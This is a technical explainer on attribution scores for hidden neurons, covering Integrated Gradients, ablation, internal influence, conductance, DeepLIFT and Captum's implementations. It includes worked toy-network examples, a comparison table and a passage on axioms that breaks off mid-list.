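# Conductance, internal influence and other attribution scores for hidden neurons

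## Hidden units, gradients and Integrated Gradients

Neuron attribution methods score the internal units of a neural network by how much each one mattered to a particular output. The main techniques come from input attribution, which scores parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. Researchers later adapted them to internal units.

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A hidden unit, or neuron, is one of the numbers computed between the input and the output. Its value on a given input is its activation.

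The word "neuron" can be ambiguous in both kinds of network discussed below. Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The units that share one set of weights form a filter. A filter that responds to red patches, for example, has one unit for each place where a red patch could be. Researchers often score the filter as a whole by adding up the scores of its units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) did this in *How Important Is a Neuron?* for Inception, a Google image classifier in which they counted 5,484 filters.

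Most language models are transformers. Each transformer block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on each token separately. The MLP expands the token's vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinearity, and projects the result back to the original size. The MLP activations are the numbers just before that last projection, and the MLP outputs are the numbers after it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which makes each activation a distinct unit in a way that each coordinate of the output is not. They also treat the same neuron at two different tokens as two units.

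A neuron score measures how much one unit mattered to one output, on one input or averaged over several. The output must be a single number, called the quantity of interest. For an image classifier, it is usually the score of one class. For a language model, it is often a difference between two scores. For example, after "The parents", Arora and colleagues take the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". A neuron score does not measure what the unit detects. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that generating an image that strongly excites a unit can reveal something about its function without showing whether any prediction depended on that unit.

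### The gradient as a saliency score

The gradient of an output with respect to some number in the network is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes a little. Standard software computes the gradients for every input in a single backward pass.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient of the class score to rank pixels. They started from a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradients. Their saliency map assigns each pixel the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. The maps carried enough information about where objects were that the team could use them to draw boxes around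 objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, with no location labels in training. The winning entry, which trained on such labels, had an error of 29.9%.

The gradient measures sensitivity, and a pixel can have a steep gradient but contribute little. A common variant therefore multiplies the gradient by the input value, just as one might multiply a coefficient by its feature value in a linear regression. Both versions use the gradient only at the actual input, which is a serious limitation.

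In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) illustrate the problem with a photograph of a reflex camera. Inception gave the correct label a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network was relying on the background, they blacked out those regions and ran the image again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the high-gradient pixels had been irrelevant. In the blacked-out image, most of the large gradients still fell outside the camera.

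### Integrated Gradients

The remedy from the same three researchers was to take gradients at many points. They set it out in full a year later (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*), and it underlies several of the neuron scores. One chooses a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, and draws a straight line from it to the actual input x. This line is the path. Integrated Gradients (IG) gives input number i the score

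$$\gamma(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(\alpha)\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

where F is the quantity of interest and γ(α) is a point on the path, with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is just the average gradient along the path. The factor in front is the distance that the input has moved from its baseline value. A score is therefore average sensitivity times total change.

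The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. As α increases, F changes at a rate equal to the sum over all inputs of the gradient times (x_i − x_i′). Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in F, and integrating each input's term separately gives its IG score, so the scores sum to the total change. ReLU networks have corners where no gradient exists, but these are rare enough along the path not to affect the result.

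A small example, extended to two inputs from one in the 2017 paper, makes this concrete. Let

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

so that the output equals x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 from then on. Take the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The output goes from 0 to 1, and the inputs must have caused that. At the input itself the sum is 4, far out on the flat part, so both gradients are zero, and so is gradient times input. Along the path the point is (α, 3α) and the sum is 4α, which reaches 1 at α = 0.25. Both gradients are therefore 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.25. The IG score of x₁ is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 and that of x₂ is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. They sum to 1, as completeness requires.

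In a real network nobody can solve the integral exactly, so one averages the gradient over evenly spaced points. In the example, with ten steps, only the points at α = 0.1 and α = 0.2 fall on the slope. The scores are then 0.2 and 0.6, and a fifth of the output is missing. With a hundred steps (counting the corner itself as flat), they are 0.24 and 0.72. Completeness therefore also provides a way to check the approximation, since more steps are needed if the scores do not add up. The 2017 paper reports that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough for an error within 5%, but that a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

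Choosing the baseline takes more judgement. The standard choice for images is a black picture, and for text it is a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero, so that the scores add up to approximately the output itself. The baseline should also be free of signal, which a near-zero output doesn't guarantee. For example, one can alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but an attribution measured from that baseline would partly describe the altered photograph.

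### Two weaknesses: saturation and the baseline

Saturation occurs when an output depends on some number but the local gradient is near zero. In the toy function, this happens at (1, 3), where both gradients vanish although the inputs account for the whole output. The usual explanation is that a network has enough evidence for its answer early on, after which more of the same evidence changes little. The 2016 experiments found saturation in Inception for all thirty images tested, both in the final scores and in the activations of intermediate layers. IG is the standard solution because its path crosses the region where the output is still rising. But the path also includes the region where the output is flat, and Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that gradients from there can still contribute heavily to the total.

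IG's scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the toy example moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where the output is already 1, both inputs score zero, even though the network, the input and the output have not changed. An input that equals its baseline value always scores zero, whatever its role, so with a black baseline IG cannot mark the black parts of a killer whale as important. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a more worrying example, a medical model with blood sugar as an input and zero as the baseline. A patient with a blood sugar of zero would be dying, but IG would give the measurement no importance. The effect is also large in ordinary use. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), IG on 500 ImageNet images scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with a mean-colour image and 0.304 with a blurred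 copy of the input, on a benchmark where higher is better. That paper promotes a rival method, so its choice of test deserves some suspicion, but a near doubling from changing only the baseline is hard to dismiss.

The most common way to reduce this dependence is to average IG over many baselines drawn from the training data, which *FRInGe* (2026) credits with more stable results in practice. However, one still has to choose the distribution to draw from. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and that a score is meaningful only relative to them. This seems right, but the assumptions are a problem mainly when nobody chose the baseline deliberately. As *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes, an explicit baseline makes clear which comparison the user wants. For example, to ask "Why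 *are* rather than *is*?" about a sentence, Arora and colleagues take the baseline from a paired sentence with "The parent" in place of "The parents".

### Ablation, the direct alternative

Ablation avoids gradients altogether. It replaces a unit's activation with a fixed value, runs the network again and measures the change in the output. According to *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), if performance drops a lot without a single neuron or filter, that unit by itself was very important to the task.

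Removing units one at a time takes a lot of computation because each unit needs its own run. Inception needs 5,484 runs per image to test every filter, and far more to test every neuron. By comparison, one backward pass gives the gradient for all units, and a path method needs a few dozen or a few hundred passes regardless of the number of units. One unit can also compensate for the loss of another, so a careful investigator would want to remove units in pairs, and 5,484 filters make about 15 million pairs.

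Ablation has a baseline problem too, because the experimenter must choose what replaces a unit's activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues switch a filter off entirely. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, clamp each neuron to its activation on a reference input, in their case an all-black image. Arora and colleagues mostly use the unit's mean over a dataset, because zero, though simpler, may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal operation. The result also depends on the quantity of interest. Nearly every unit in an image network would look dispensable if judged by overall accuracy. The experiments in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) showed that removing one unit barely changed that figure but significantly reduced accuracy on some classes.

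The effects of removing inputs one at a time also may not sum to the effect of removing them all. In the toy example, setting x₁ to zero leaves the sum at 3 and the output at 1, and setting x₂ to zero also leaves the output at 1. Both drops are 0, yet removing both inputs lowers the output from 1 to 0. With the function min(x₁, x₂) at the same input, removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two drops sum to 2 even though removing both lowers the output by only 1. IG scores sum to 1 in both cases.

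Even so, ablation has one strong advantage, which is that it measures the effect of actually changing the network. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore judge a neuron score by how well it predicts the effect of ablation, and much of the later evidence comes from such comparisons. Given the toy example, however, disagreement with ablation does not always count against a score.

### What to ask of a neuron score

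The best-known neuron scores, including conductance and internal influence, apply gradients and Integrated Gradients (IG) to hidden units. Conductance is the part of the IG attribution that flows through a given unit. Internal influence is the gradient at the unit, averaged over a chosen set of inputs.

Neuron scores could in principle add a good deal to a saliency map of the input. IG on inputs depends only on the function that the network computes, so two networks with identical outputs receive identical maps even if their internals are quite different. An input map therefore cannot show how the computation is divided within the network, though neuron scores might. But a high score for a filter is not much use until someone has worked out what the filter responds to, and the answer may only lead back to the pixels that the input map had already marked.

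The second question is whether saturation and baseline dependence also arise inside the network. There is reason to expect both. Hidden units feed later layers that can saturate just as the final output does, and a score computed along the path from a black image to a photograph still depends on the black image as its baseline.

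## How each neuron score is calculated

A neuron's score can use its activation, the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and how fast the activation changes as the input moves away from the baseline. The scores differ in which of these quantities they include and where along that path they measure them.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to make them disagree:

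$$h_1 = 2x, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 2x - 1), \qquad F = \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 1)$$

The baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1. The network extends an example by Dhamdhere and colleagues with a single hidden unit, which doubles the input before the output is capped at 1. (Their paper prints "max" for the cap, but the reasoning only works with "min".)

As x goes from 0 to 0.5, h₁ rises from 0 to 1, h₂ stays at 0, and F rises from 0 to its maximum of 1. As x goes from 0.5 to 1, h₁ rises to 2 and h₂ rises to 1, but F stays at 1. So the gradient of F with respect to either hidden unit is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half.

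All the scores split the network in two at the chosen layer. The lower part, h, turns the input into activations, and the upper part, g, turns the activations into the output, so F(x) = g(h(x)). Below, ∂F/∂h_j means the gradient of the upper part with respect to unit j. Software computes it by running the backward pass from the output and stopping at the chosen layer.

### Activation and gradient times activation

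The simplest score is the activation itself, which gives (2, 1) for (h₁, h₂). The idea is that an inactive ReLU unit passes nothing on, so an active one is more likely to matter. But the activation contains no information about the layers above, so a unit can score high even if its outgoing weights are zero. ReLU activations are also never negative, so they cannot show whether a unit pushed the output up or down, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out.

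A ranking of neurons by activation also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. If you halve a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias, and double its outgoing weights, its activation halves but the network still computes the same function.

Gradient times activation includes the effect on the output:

$$\mathrm{GA}_j(x) = h_j(x)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}(x)$$

It is a first-order estimate of ablation. Suppose that one sets unit j to zero and leaves the rest of the layer alone. The activation changes by 0 − h_j. If the gradient stayed the same all the way down to zero, the output would become

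$$F(x) - h_j(x)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}(x)$$

and the drop would be exactly the score. The estimate is exact when the output depends linearly on h_j between its current value and zero, and it can be badly wrong otherwise. Halving the activation and doubling the outgoing weights now makes no difference, because the gradient doubles as the activation halves.

The same argument works for a replacement value r other than zero. The estimated drop is then (h_j − r) times the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues call this "gradient × difference-from-reference" when r is the unit's activation on the reference input. In the small network, both units are 0 on the baseline, so the two versions give the same scores. At x = 1, h₁ + h₂ is 3, which is above the cap, so both gradients are zero and the scores are (0, 0).

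Taylor pruning shrinks trained networks. It uses this estimate with the training loss as the quantity of interest, and deletes the units whose removal should change the loss least.

Grad-CAM, a common method for drawing heat maps over images, also multiplies gradients by activations. According to *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of the documentation for the open-source PyTorch library Captum, Grad-CAM averages each filter's gradient over all positions, multiplies the filter's activations by that average, and adds up the results across filters at each position. The original method ends with a ReLU that removes negative values, but Captum's *Layer Attribution* reference notes that the library omits this step by default to keep the signs. Because Grad-CAM sums over filters, it produces one number per position in the picture, which makes it an input saliency map built from hidden units. To score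 a filter, one would sum over positions instead.

### Internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average the gradient over many inputs. Their measure, which later papers call internal influence, has three settings. The slice is the place where one cuts the network into h and g. The quantity of interest can be a single score, such as the one for "sports car", or that score minus the score for "convertible". The distribution of interest, P, says which inputs to average over. The influence of unit j is

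$$\chi_j(F, P) = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\right|_{h(x)} P(x)\, dx$$

In practice, one draws inputs from P, calculates the gradient at the unit for each of them, and takes the mean.

The choice of P changes the question considerably. If P puts all its weight on one image (a point mass), internal influence is simply the gradient at that image. If P covers all images of cats, a high score means that the "cat" output is sensitive to the unit across the class. An average over the whole dataset finds units that are influential in general. P can also be uniform along the straight line from a baseline to one input, which gives

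$$\mathrm{II}_j(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

Leino and colleagues describe this last version as similar to Integrated Gradients, but their own removal experiments rank units by individual images and by class averages. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the line version against conductance, and Captum implements only that version under the name "internal influence". Most published comparisons with internal influence therefore cover only one version of it, and arguably not the one that Leino and colleagues cared about most.

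In the small network, a point mass at x = 1 gives scores of (0, 0), because the gradients there are zero. The line version gives (0.5, 0.5), because both gradients are 1 along half of the path.

Internal influence is the change in output per unit of activation. Like the activation, it depends on a unit's scale, but in the opposite direction. Halving a unit's activation and doubling its outgoing weights doubles its influence. Shrikumar and colleagues say internal influence performs poorly in practice because it doesn't account for scale, but I don't think this is a defect for every purpose.

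 Someone who wants to know which units would move the output most if nudged is asking for a rate.

To turn the rate into an amount, one can multiply it by the unit's total change in activation between baseline and input:

$$\mathrm{MG}_j(x) = \bigl(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\bigr)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

This score, the mean gradient times change, equals the activation difference multiplied by the line version of internal influence. It has the same form as Integrated Gradients, with hidden units in place of input pixels, but it lacks completeness, so the scores need not sum to the change in F. In the small network, the scores are 2 × 0.5 = 1 for h₁ and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for h₂. They sum to 1.5, although F changes by only 1.

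The extra 0.5 comes from h₂. Its gradient is nonzero only in the first half of the path, when h₂ is constant, and h₂ changes only in the second half, when the gradient is zero. Multiplying the average gradient by the total change in activation therefore gives h₂ a positive score, even though its changes never affected the output.

### Conductance

Conductance avoids this by multiplying before averaging. Dhamdhere and colleagues derived it by splitting the Integrated Gradients score of each input according to the hidden units that it passes through. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to input i is a sum over the units of the layer:

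$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Each term is the part of the sensitivity to input i that runs through unit j. Putting a single term into the Integrated Gradients formula gives the conductance of unit j for input i:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^{\,j}(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

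where both gradients are those at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The total conductance of the unit is the sum over all inputs:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cond}_i^{\,j}(x)$$

The scores can be arranged in a grid with a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit. Each row sums to that input's Integrated Gradients score, each column sums to that unit's total conductance, and the whole grid sums to F(x) − F(x′). Dhamdhere and colleagues use the column totals to rank filters, and the entries in a filter's column to show which pixels it responded to when it affected the prediction.

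The earlier toy function, F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), illustrates the calculation. Its only hidden unit is u = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which falls from 1 at the baseline to 0 at the input. The gradient of F with respect to u is −1 everywhere. The gradient of u with respect to either input is −1 on the first quarter of the path and 0 afterwards. The product of the two gradients is therefore 1 for a quarter of the path, so the conductance of u is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 for x₁ and 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 for x₂, which total 1. These values match the Integrated Gradients scores because the inputs affect F only through u.

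This unit raised the output because its activation fell from 1 at the reference to 0 at the input. Gradient times activation gives it a score of 0 because its activation at the input is already 0, so setting it to zero would change nothing. Its internal influence is −1, which correctly shows that more activation would lower the output but is misleading as a measure of the unit's contribution. Gradient times difference from the reference gives −1 × (0 − 1) = 1, the same as its conductance.

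Completeness over a layer holds only if every route from input to output passes through that layer. In a transformer, each block adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which also carries information around the block. The conductances of one block's MLP activations therefore add up to only the part of the change in the output that comes through those activations.

### Total conductance as a path through the hidden layer

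The definition contains the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to every input, and calculating these gradients takes a lot of computation. Shrikumar and colleagues found that the total can be calculated without them.

Write h_j(α) for the activation of unit j when the network receives the point x′ + α(x − x′). As α increases, input i changes at the constant rate x_i − x_i′, so one can replace that factor by dx_i/dα and move it inside the integral. Moving the sum over inputs inside as well gives

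$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\right) d\alpha$$

The sum in brackets is the chain rule again. It adds up the effects of all the moving inputs on unit j, so it is just the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the path:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

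Total conductance is therefore the sum, along the whole path, of the gradient at the unit times each small change in the unit's activation. Sundararajan and colleagues had already defined the same kind of integral, called Path Integrated Gradients, for inputs that follow an arbitrary curve. Here the curve is the one that the layer's activations trace as the input moves in a straight line.

In the small network, h₁ changes at a rate of 2 throughout, and the gradient is 1 for the first half, so its conductance is 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1. h₂ doesn't change while the gradient is 1, and changes at a rate of 2 only while the gradient is 0, so its conductance is 0. The two scores sum to 1, which is the actual change in F.

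The formula also shows exactly when the mean gradient times change goes wrong. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance, so

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \mathrm{MG}_j(x) + \mathrm{Cov}_\alpha\!\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j},\ \frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\right)$$

where the covariance is over points spread evenly along the path. The two scores agree if either the gradient or the rate of change is constant. The rate is constant for h₁, which scores 1 both ways. For h₂ the covariance is −0.5, because the unit moves only where the gradient is low. Inputs on a straight line always move at a constant rate, which is why the original Integrated Gradients formula can put the total change outside the integral without losing completeness.

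### The algorithm and its cost

To calculate total conductance for a whole layer, Shrikumar and colleagues replace the integral by a sum over n steps:

1. Take the points x⁽ⁱ⁾ = x′ + (i/n)(x − x′), for i from 0 to n.
2. Run the network on each point and record the layer's activations.
3. For each point after the baseline, run a backward pass from F to the layer to get the gradient at every unit.
4. For each unit, multiply the gradient at each point by the change in activation since the previous point, and add up the products.

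As a formula, the score is

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr)\,\Bigl[h_j\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr) - h_j\bigl(x^{(i-1)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Scoring every unit in the layer takes n + 1 forward passes and n backward passes in total, so computation grows in proportion to n, as it does for Integrated Gradients on inputs. Applying the original definition literally with standard backward passes requires a separate pass from each hidden unit down to the input at every step. For a layer of 1,000 units and 100 steps, that is 100,000 backward passes, compared with 100 for the shortcut. Dhamdhere and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that their implementation scaled badly, so they limited their ablation study to 100 images.

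With n = 10 in the small network, four points fall on the slope and each step changes h₁ by 0.2, so the score of h₁ is 0.8. This is too low for the same reason as in the earlier ten-step example. The score of h₂ is 0.

Captum uses the same shortcut but takes the gradient at the start of each step instead of the end. With ten evenly spaced steps, this gives exactly 1 for h₁, because the corner at x = 0.5 falls on one of the points. The two rules converge as the number of steps n grows, but they can differ sharply when n is small. With a single step, the end-of-step rule multiplies the gradient at the input by the difference from the baseline, which gives (0, 0). The start-of-step rule uses the gradient at the baseline instead and gives (2, 1).

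Shrikumar and colleagues named their version Neuron Integrated Gradients. It gives the column totals of the grid but not the individual entries, so finding which pixels acted through a filter still requires the gradients between the filter and the pixels. Computing these is practical for a single unit. Captum has a separate routine that multiplies the two gradients at each point on the path, averages the products and scales the average by each input's distance from the baseline.

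### The hidden layer as an input

Dhamdhere and colleagues describe this shortcut differently in a remark in the ICLR 2019 version of the conductance paper. They describe Shrikumar's method as treating the hidden activations as inputs to the rest of the network and applying Integrated Gradients there. They present this as an alternative to conductance that requires less computation but cannot be broken down by input.

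The derivation by Shrikumar and colleagues integrates along the activations that the hidden layer takes on when the network receives x′ + α(x − x′). This path usually bends because the layers below are nonlinear, whereas ordinary Integrated Gradients on the layer would follow a straight line from its baseline activations to its actual ones. Later in the same ICLR paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues note that integrating along Shrikumar and colleagues' path gives exactly the conductance formula. The two methods therefore have the same total, and the remark is correct only about the missing breakdown by input. The straight line gives a different score, and the paper uses a theorem to argue against it.

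In the small network, the induced path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) as only h₁ changes, then to (2, 1). It turns where F reaches its maximum, so h₁ accounts for the whole increase. On the straight line, both units change together through the points (2t, t), where t runs from 0 to 1. Their sum is 3t, which reaches 1 at t = 1/3. The gradient of F with respect to each unit is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying by the changes of 2 and 1 gives scores of 2/3 for h₁ and 1/3 for h₂.

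These scores also sum to 1, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either path. One reason to prefer the induced path is that the straight line passes through states the network never produces, such as (1, 0.5). When h₁ is 1, the input is 0.5 and h₂ must be 0. However, the induced path gives h₂ no credit simply because h₂ becomes active later as the input is scaled up, whereas the actual network receives x = 1 and computes both units at the same time.

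Captum implements the straight-line version as Layer Integrated Gradients. The two paths are the same when the layer's activations change linearly with the input along the path.

Papers on language models often use the name Integrated Gradients for neuron scores without making the path obvious. Arora and colleagues multiply the difference in a unit's activation between two paired sentences by a mean gradient, which looks like the mean gradient times change. But they take the gradients at points that interpolate the activation itself:

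$$\mathrm{IGact}_v(x; x') = \Delta v \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m(M, x;\ \mathrm{do}\ v = v_\alpha)}{\partial v}\, d\alpha, \qquad v_\alpha = v(x') + \alpha\,\Delta v$$

Here m is the quantity of interest, M is the model, Δv is v(x) − v(x′), and "do" means overwriting the unit's activation while the model runs on the original sentence x. If there is no paired sentence, the interpolation starts from zero instead.

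If only one unit moves and the integral is exact, this formula is the same as ablation, because adding up the gradient along the unit's own range gives the difference between the output with the original activation and the output with the replacement. In the small network that difference is 0 for each unit, since the other one keeps F at 1. There would be little reason to calculate it this way, since several passes per unit take more compute than a single ablation. Moving all the units of a layer together takes much less compute and gives the straight-line scores (2/3, 1/3). Other methods in this literature interpolate the model's input, which gives the mean gradient times change, with scores (1, 0.5). The same name can therefore refer to three different sets of numbers, and a reader has to check which quantity the code interpolates.

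### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, an earlier attribution method from a group that included Shrikumar and Kundaje, also works on hidden units. It compares the network's activations on the actual input with those on a reference input, and replaces the gradient with a multiplier. In the simplest version, the Rescale rule, a nonlinearity's multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Multipliers combine through the layers by the chain rule, as gradients do. A unit's score is its multiplier times the difference between its activation on the actual input and its activation on the reference input.

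In the small network, the sum h₁ + h₂ goes from 0 to 3 and F goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/3 and the scores are 2/3 and 1/3. They match the straight-line scores because there is only one nonlinearity above the layer. With several nonlinear layers, the two methods can differ.

DeepLIFT doesn't integrate along a path, so it is much faster, and its scores add up to the change in the output. A second rule, RevealCancel, handles some cases in which both Rescale and Integrated Gradients fail. The main theoretical objection is that the multipliers depend on how the network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Shrikumar and colleagues accept this objection in their 2018 paper, even though DeepLIFT did well in their tests.

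### What Captum calculates

Captum implements nearly all of these scores, and many researchers will first encounter them there. It divides its routines into layer attribution, which scores the units of a layer by their effect on the output, and neuron attribution, which mostly scores the inputs by their effect on one unit. Captum's Neuron Integrated Gradients is a neuron attribution method. It treats the chosen unit's activation as the output and attributes it to the inputs, so in the small network it gives x a score of 2 for h₁ and 1 for h₂. Shrikumar and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which Captum calls Layer Conductance.

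Captum has no routine called mean gradient times change, but its Layer GradientSHAP can estimate this score. It averages the gradients at random points between the baseline and the input, then multiplies the average by the difference in the layer's activations. With a single baseline and no added noise, the expected value of the result is the mean gradient times change. For DeepLIFT, Captum supports only the Rescale rule.

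By default, Layer Conductance uses 50 steps, with points chosen by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which normally gives each point its own weight. The routine does not use these weights, so it computes a simple step-by-step sum and does not gain the accuracy that the scheme usually provides. It can report the gap between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x′), but more steps will not close that gap if other routes bypass the layer.

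If the user specifies no baseline, Captum uses zeros. Zeros can represent a black image, but many image pipelines subtract the average colour first, in which case zeros represent that average colour.

### The scores side by side

The last score for the small network is ablation. Setting h₁ to zero leaves h₂ at 1 and F at 1, and setting h₂ to zero leaves h₁ at 2 and F at 1. Setting both to zero lowers F from 1 to 0.

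| Score | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | 3 | How strongly does the unit respond to this input? |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | Judging by the local slope, how far would the output fall if the unit were zero? |
| Internal influence on the line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | How sensitive is the output to the unit, on average, between baseline and input? |
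| Mean gradient times change | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | How much would the unit's total change have moved the output at that average sensitivity? |
| Conductance | 1 | 0 | 1 | How much of the output's change came through the unit as the input moved from the baseline? |
| Integrated Gradients on a straight line in the layer | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | How would the change divide if all units moved in proportion from their baseline activations? |
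| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | How would the change divide if each nonlinearity had one constant slope between reference and input? |
| Ablation of one unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does the output need this unit while the other remains? |

Internal influence sums to 1 here by coincidence. Doubling h₁ and halving its outgoing weight would leave the network's output unchanged but reduce the influence of h₁ to 0.25 and the sum to 0.75.

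The zeros in the table have different causes. Gradient times activation gives zeros because F is flat at x = 1. It would still give h₁ a zero if h₁ were the only unit and removing it lowered F to 0. Single ablation gives zeros because either unit alone can keep F at its maximum. Conductance gives h₂ a zero because F has stopped rising by the time h₂ becomes active.

The conductance of h₁ would mislead a researcher who wants to delete units safely, since the network can do without h₁. Ablating one unit at a time, however, would reveal nothing about what first drove the output up. No single pair of scores for (h₁, h₂) is correct, so anyone who calls one unit "more important" needs to specify which of these questions they are answering.

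## What the axioms prove and what they leave open

One way to choose between neuron scores is to list the properties a good score should have, called axioms, and prove which scores have them. Ideally, only one score has them all. Leino and colleagues did this for internal influence, and Dhamdhere and colleagues did it for conductance. They reached different scores because they started from different axioms, some of which contradict each other.

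### The axioms for internal influence

Leino and colleagues begin with the inputs of a network. They ask what the influence of input i should be, given a quantity of interest F and a distribution of interest P, and propose three axioms:

1. Linear agreement: if F is a weighted sum of the inputs, the influence of an input is its weight.
2. Distributional marginality: if two functions have the same gradient with respect to input i at every point that P can produce, then input i has the same influence in both.
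3. Distribution linearity: if P is a mixture of several distributions, the influence under P is the same mixture of the influences under each of them.

The second axiom adapts a principle from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint gain among players. The principle is that a player's importance should depend only on what that player contributes. Leino and colleagues apply it only to points that P can produce. This restriction is meant to keep a network's unpredictable behaviour on inputs unlike its usual ones from affecting the scores.

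Only the averaged gradient satisfies all three axioms. To prove this, suppose P puts all its weight on a single input a, where the gradient of F with respect to xᵢ is 3. The linear function 3xᵢ has the same gradient there, so by marginality xᵢ has the same influence in both functions. By linear agreement, that influence is 3. So at a single point, influence must equal the gradient. Every other P is a mixture of single points, so by distribution linearity the influence is the average of the gradient over P.

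Two more axioms extend the result to hidden units. Slice invariance requires that a unit's influence stay the same however one divides the rest of the network, as long as the unit computes the same thing and the output depends on it in the same way. Preprocessing requires that a hidden unit that perfectly computes the value of some input from the other inputs have the same influence as that input.

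To score unit j, Leino and colleagues choose a cut where the lower part passes on the original inputs together with h_j, and the upper part computes everything else. Unit j is then another input to the upper part, so the earlier result applies. The theorem as printed lists only the last two axioms, but giving every input and unit a score of zero would satisfy both, so the proof also needs the first three.

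The result depends largely on the linear agreement axiom. If that axiom instead set an input's influence at a point to its weight times its value there, the same proof would single out gradient times input, averaged over P. The theorem therefore assumes that sensitivity is the thing to measure, and shows how to extend it from linear functions to all others. The axioms also leave the choice of P to the user, and the measure is unique only for a given P. In the small network from the previous section (h₁ = 2x, h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1), F = min(h₁ + h₂, 1), with x going from 0 to 1), it gives (0, 0) if P contains only the input x = 1, and (0.5, 0.5) if P is uniform along the line from 0 to 1.

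### The axioms for conductance

The first version of the conductance paper contained no uniqueness result, and Dhamdhere and colleagues said so, defending their definition as "mathematically natural". The ICLR 2019 version adds what they call a partial axiomatization. Its axioms concern the upper part of the network, g, which turns the hidden activations into the output:

1. Linearity: if g = a·g₁ + b·g₂, then each unit's score for g is a times its score for g₁ plus b times its score for g₂.
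2. Insensitivity: if the gradient of g with respect to a unit is zero at every setting of the layer, the unit's score is zero.
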